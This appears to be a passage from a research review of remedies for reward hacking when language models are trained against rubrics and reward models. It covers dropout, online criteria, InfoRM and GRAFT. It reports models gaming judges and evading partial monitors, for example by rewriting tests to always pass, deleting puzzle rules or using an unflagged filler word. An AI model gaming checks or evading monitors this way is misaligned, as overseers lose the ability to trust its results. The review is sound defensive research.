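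Dropping half the criteria raised the average score late in training by 2.0 points in medicine (based on rounded figures) and 7.0 in science, but the highest scores changed much less. Stopping the ordinary medical run at its peak would give a producer that scores 31.2, slightly above the late average with half the criteria dropped. In science, stopping at the peak would beat that average by about 10 points. Noise tends to inflate the highest reading, which could explain the difference in medicine but not in science.

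Dropout slows the decline but doesn't prevent it. By step 600, the science score had fallen 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria dropped, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. Dropout is most useful to a developer who can't run frequent checks with a reference judge and may stop training too late.

Much of the late gain in medicine was in the substance of the answers. At step 600, answers with dropout met 44.0 per cent of the criteria on taking account of the patient's situation, compared with 31.3 per cent without it. The rate on communication criteria hardly changed.

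Yang and colleagues ran almost every setting only once, and the one they repeated gave different results. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the medical rubrics twice with half the criteria dropped separately, and its late scores were 26.2 and 23.1. The first is 3 points above the 23.2 scored without dropout, and the second is about the same. The advantage of block dropout on these rubrics is equally uncertain, because it beat separate dropout by 2.8 points in the later pair of runs and lost by 1.1 in the earlier pair. The science results are more consistent. Dropout raised scores at all three model sizes, by 2.1 to 7.0 points, and block dropout added another 1.5 to 2.2.

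Dropping 60 per cent of the criteria lowered the late medical score by 0.5 points, possibly because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that matters. Yang and colleagues also tried a simplified version of POW3R, a method that gives more weight to the criteria on which a group's answers currently differ most. Its late score was 27.0, lower than with no remedy. They suggest this may be because the criteria given more weight are the ones the producer is learning to game.

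Dropout, which removes criteria at random, can't supply a criterion that the rubric lacks. Mahmoud and colleagues found that accurate marking still favoured worse answers when the rubric left out important faults. Dropout also suspends penalties that the rubric does contain, so if half the criteria are dropped, a dangerous claim goes unpenalised on about half the steps. Yang and colleagues suggest exempting essential criteria from dropout, but they haven't tested this.

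### Adding criteria during training

Another approach is to change the rubric as the producer finds new ways to score well. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rubric for a question about detecting carbon dioxide, which awards 9 points for saying that the gas turns limewater milky. An answer that adds an irrelevant fact about solubility earns the same 9 points, and a rubric written in advance is unlikely to include a criterion against that fact.

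Their method adds four operations to each training step:

1. The current producer writes several answers to a prompt, and an earlier version writes several more.
2. A language model compares eight pairs, each with one answer from either version. It turns differences that the rubric doesn't cover into new weighted criteria.
3. The model merges duplicates, leaving about eight new criteria.
4. The training judge marks the answers against the old and new criteria together.

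Rezaei and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,500 everyday prompts with human-written rubrics. The second column below gives the score on prompts kept out of training, also graded with human-written rubrics.

| Criteria used in training | Human rubrics | AlpacaEval win rate | AlpacaEval, length-adjusted | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 55.4 | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 |
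| Human-written | 61.0 | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 |
| Human-written, plus fixed general requirements | 59.4 | 44.4 | 30.3 | 53.8 |
| Human-written, plus criteria drawn from single answers | 62.9 | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 |
| Human-written, plus criteria drawn from pairs | 63.2 | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 |

Criteria drawn from pairs raised the ordinary AlpacaEval win rate by 8.6 points over human-written rubrics alone, but raised the length-adjusted rate by only 2.4. The human-written rubrics had raised the ordinary rate by 16.4 points without raising the adjusted rate, so much of the apparent improvement probably came from longer answers.

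A theoretical bound on the error in each training update supports the method. If true quality is a weighted sum of criteria and some are missing from the rubric, the error is at most a constant times the total weight of the missing ones. Adding a missing criterion lowers this bound, but adding a mistaken one introduces a new error. Rezaei and colleagues didn't track a training judge against a reference judge, so they didn't measure gaming directly. The method also requires eight comparisons for every prompt at every step, and there are more criteria to mark.

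*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) used changing rubrics to train an 8-billion-parameter model that searches the web and writes reports with citations. GPT-4.1 wrote the initial criteria after a web search, and these stayed in use throughout training. At each step, GPT-4.1 read the model's latest answers and search results, then added criteria that rewarded useful new content or penalized bad habits, such as copying sources word for word to make citations look accurate. The method discarded any added criterion on which all answers got the same mark and, of the rest, kept only those with the widest spread of marks.

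Without the added criteria, the average score on three tests was up to 2 points lower, and the difference grew as training continued. In shorter runs with fixed rubrics, the HealthBench score rose from 37.5 to 37.9 when the rubric writer could search for facts, but fell to 34.8 when it couldn't.

The method doesn't need a stronger model to write or apply the criteria. Shao and colleagues replaced both GPT models with Qwen3-8B, the model they had built the producer from. After 1,000 steps, the producer averaged 58.3 over four tests, compared with 59.6 with the GPT models and 53.9 before reinforcement learning. The full training run used a lot of compute, at 27,000 GPU-hours.

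If the rubric changes during training, a score of 0.7 at step 100 reflects a different standard from the same score at step 1,000, so developers need a fixed test to see whether the answers are improving. Shan and Shao warn that updating the rubric and the producer together can create feedback loops, let the criteria drift from their purpose and increase dependence on the judge. *MetaRubric* (2026) tries to limit drift by preserving the original rubric's requirements while revising the criteria in response to the producer's errors. It also makes credit depend on whether the answer contains supported content.

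### Criteria against known tricks

When a developer already knows a trick, the simplest response is to add a fixed criterion against it. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes criteria added to every prompt to prevent gaming. Without them, the model tended to write overlong answers or insert stray text that misled the judge into giving high marks. The comparison was qualitative, so it doesn't show how much the criteria helped.

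Rezaei and colleagues' third row shows the effect of the general requirements that Viswanathan and colleagues had added to their checklists, such as addressing the request directly without irrelevant material. These requirements lowered the score on human-written rubrics by 1.6 points, but raised the length-adjusted AlpacaEval rate by 2.3 and Arena-Hard by 1.4. On the length-adjusted measure, they did almost as well as new criteria at every step and took far less computing. However, a fixed requirement can't be written with an unfamiliar trick in mind.

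Models can sometimes make up for failing at the main task by collecting easy points. *LongTraceRL* (2026), a method for training models to reason over long documents, combines a mark for the correct final answer with a rubric score, but gives rubric credit only when the final answer is correct. Without this rule, the average test score fell from 59.0 to 57.1, and training pushed the model toward listing plausible names from the documents.

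Suppose correctness counts for 70 per cent of the reward and the rubric for 30. A wrong answer that meets 80 per cent of the rubric scores 0.24, or 0 under the rule that wrong answers earn nothing. If every answer in a group is wrong, GRPO without the rule reinforces the one with the most rubric points, whereas with the rule they all score 0 and GRPO learns nothing from the group. The rule works only where someone can check the final answer.

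When a task has no single correct answer, a stricter rule gives credit only to answers that meet every criterion. In *AdvancedIF*, this rule raised the average score to 58.1, compared with 53.6 for partial credit, although partial credit did better on one of the test's three parts. The rule is hardest to use with long rubrics, because GRPO can't learn from a group of answers if none of them meets every criterion.

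### Correcting one bias can strengthen another

Penalising a bad habit doesn't guarantee that the producer will replace it with a good one. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) penalised length while training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO against a public reward model. They subtracted λ points from the score for every 100 tokens, and ran the training four times at each of three settings, with λ at 0, 4 and 8.

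| Measure | No length penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, open-ended factual questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the model became more confident and much less accurate on open-ended questions. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Training without the penalty had left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused both changes.

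Lamparth and colleagues explain that a length penalty discourages cautious qualifications because they add words, and that reward models tend to give higher scores to answers that sound confident. This explanation fits the rise in confidence, but it doesn't prove that the rise caused the loss of accuracy, because the penalty may also have discouraged useful reasoning.

A length penalty could also encourage sycophancy, because sycophantic replies can be shorter, but in the training experiment it caused no statistically significant change in sycophancy. A separate analysis covered 14,375 replies from eight models to posts by people whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that endorsed the poster were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, after adjusting for the model and the post.

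A small calculation shows why a correction can have different effects on different producers. Suppose a score rewards length with weight *w*<sub>L</sub> and confidence with weight *w*<sub>C</sub>. In the starting producer's answers, both features are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and they have a correlation of ρ. If training maximises the score minus a KL penalty of strength β, confidence rises by

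$$\frac{w_C + \rho\,w_L}{\beta}$$

Setting all three constants to 1 and then removing the reward for length (*w*<sub>L</sub> = 0) gives these results:

| Correlation between length and confidence | Rise in confidence before the correction | Rise in confidence after the correction |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| +0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |

Every row uses the same correction, but it doubles the rise in confidence in the first row and reduces it by a third in the last. The outcome depends on how the two features correlate in this producer's own answers, which a benchmark of answers written by other models doesn't show.

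Lamparth and colleagues prove a stronger result. They construct four starting producers for which every measurement on a fixed test set is identical, even if the tester knows the true quality of each test answer. After training on the corrected score, the first producer improves without picking up a new bias, the second improves but picks one up, the third picks one up and either stays the same or gets worse, and the fourth gets worse without a new bias.

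A re-examination of a published method for removing length bias found that it reduced the average correlation between reward and length across all answers to the AlpacaEval prompts from 0.316 to 0.037. Within individual prompts, however, the four strongest reward models all favoured shorter answers after the correction, and in three of them this bias was stronger than their original bias towards longer answers. The within-prompt figures matter more for training with GRPO.

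They propose testing the correction on answers the producer writes after optimisation, by either best-of-*n* selection or a short training run. The test should measure correctness, length, stated confidence and sycophancy, and cover at least two starting producers from different model families. None of the 30 published works they surveyed reported all the evidence needed to show that one bias had been removed without another replacing it. Their proof that such a test is sufficient assumes that the tester can measure true quality and has listed every irrelevant feature, so an unlisted bias could still replace length.

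### Filtering what the reward model can use

Instead of correcting named biases one at a time, a developer can limit what information reaches the reward. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, train a reward model called InfoRM to compress its input before scoring it. If *X* is the pair of answers, *S* the compressed version and *Y* the human preference, training maximises

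$$I(S;Y) - \beta\, I(X;S \mid Y)$$

where *I* is mutual information. The first term favours keeping information that predicts the preference, and the second favours discarding the rest. This can remove accidental details, but a bias that runs through the preference data, such as a preference for longer answers, helps to predict people's choices and can pass through the filter.

Miao and colleagues also found that answers GPT-4 labelled as gaming tended to look unusual in the compressed space, so they added a penalty for distance from the starting model's typical answers in that space. Unlike a KL penalty, this allows new wording if the features that predict preferences stay within their usual range. But it could also penalise an unusually good answer.

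GPT-4 compared responses from producers based on Qwen2.5-7B. On helpfulness prompts, the producer trained with InfoRM won 71.1 per cent of comparisons against one trained with an ordinary reward model and lost 13.4 per cent. On harmlessness prompts, it won 29.7 per cent and lost 37.8 per cent against one trained with an ordinary reward model and a KL penalty. With the distance penalty added to InfoRM, it won 33.9 per cent and lost 27.1 per cent. InfoRM's advantage therefore depends on the task and on what the developer was already using.

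### Confining what the producer learns from cheating

If a monitor catches some forms of gaming but misses others, subtracting points for flagged answers can teach the producer to use the forms it misses. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with simple questions such as "What color is a banana?" The scorer wrongly gave a bonus for using "actually", "exactly", "quite" or "indeed", and the monitor recognised every word except "indeed". When flagged answers lost points, the model learned to use "indeed" consistently.

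An alternative, GRAFT, adds two small sets of neurons to the model and leaves the original model unchanged. When the monitor flags an answer, training on that answer updates only one set, called the forget adapter, which the developer removes after training. All other answers update both sets. The monitor never changes the reward, so the model gets no extra reward for avoiding a flag. In most versions, the developer trains the model without the forget adapter part of the time, so that it still works after the adapter is removed.

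The main experiment trained Qwen3-8B on arithmetic puzzles in which the model had to return both a solution and the program that tested it. The model could cheat in three ways, but the monitor recognised only one of them, which was to replace the test with a program that always passed. A penalty eliminated that trick, but the model then cheated on about 26 per cent of puzzles by deleting the rule that each number may be used only once, and the monitor would have detected none of this cheating.

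With GRAFT, the complete model used the detectable trick on up to 38 per cent of puzzles during training. After Ward and colleagues removed the forget adapter, cheating of every kind fell almost to zero. On a version of the puzzles where cheating was impossible, the model solved about 16 percentage points more than before training. When they instead updated both adapters on every answer and then removed one, cheating was still about 22 per cent, so the routing was essential.

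GRAFT can fail if what the model learns from detected cheating has little in common with the cheating the monitor misses. It also often did worse on the intended task than a penalty did. If every answer in training is a cheat, the model has no honest answers to learn from. That could be a serious problem with rubrics, because a long answer often deserves only some of its credit. Flagging the whole answer would also keep its good parts out of the retained adapter.

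All the reinforcement-learning tests used models of at most 8 billion parameters and simple programmed monitors, not language-model judges. A separate experiment trained a 32-billion-parameter model on existing examples of coding work. When instructed to cheat, the GRAFT model cheated on none of 99 test tasks, while the untrained model cheated on about 30 per cent. Without that instruction, the results were less clear, and each method had only one run.

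### Choosing a remedy

A developer should diagnose the fault before choosing a remedy, since a method that helps with one fault may do nothing for another.

| Diagnosed fault | Remedy to try | Evidence | Main cost or side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The training judge gives undeserved credit | A stronger judge, possibly with dropout | In late medical training, dropping half the criteria cut the share of criteria with disputed credit from 40.4 to 37.2 per cent (Yang and colleagues) | A stronger judge costs more for every answer |
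| Answers get worse late in the run | Stop at the best version, or use dropout if checks are infrequent | Dropout raised late scores by 2.0 points in medicine and 7.0 in science | Penalties are suspended on some steps |
| The rubric omits a fault that appears during training | Add criteria from the producer's latest answers | Removing the added criteria cost up to 2 points (Shao and colleagues) | More judging, and no fixed standard for the training score |
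| The producer uses a known trick | Add a fixed criterion against it | General requirements raised a length-adjusted win rate by 2.3 points (Rezaei and colleagues) | New tricks get through |
| Easy points make up for a wrong answer | Give rubric credit only to correct answers | Average score of 59.0, against 57.1 without the rule (*LongTraceRL*) | Needs answers that someone can check |
| A reward model overrates one feature | Correct it, then measure other features in the trained producer's answers | A length penalty raised confidence and lowered factual accuracy (Lamparth and colleagues) | Another bias may replace the first |
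| A reward model uses many irrelevant details | Filter its input with InfoRM | Large gains over an ordinary reward model, but mixed results against a KL penalty (Miao and colleagues) | Consistent biases in the data remain |
| A monitor catches only some cheating | Confine updates from flagged answers with GRAFT | Cheating fell almost to zero in an 8-billion-parameter model (Ward and colleagues) | Sometimes weaker performance on the intended task |

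Many of these remedies could work together, but the experiments mostly tested them separately. *RubricArmor*, which attacks and repairs a rubric before training, describes its method as complementary to methods such as dropout, but doesn't report a run that uses both. Dropout also hasn't been tested with criteria added during training, or in a version that never removes penalties for false claims. Both dropout and added criteria keep the weighted sum that *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* identified as part of the problem in medicine, so they would be worth testing with that paper's all-or-nothing groups.

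*DR Tulu* keeps the added criteria on which answers differ most, but POW3R gave similar criteria more weight and did worse than ordinary training. Adding new criteria may prevent the harm that Yang and colleagues observed, but nobody has compared the two approaches in the same run. The most useful next test of GRAFT would be to have a language-model judge flag undeserved rubric credit, since such judges make less predictable mistakes than the programmed monitors did.
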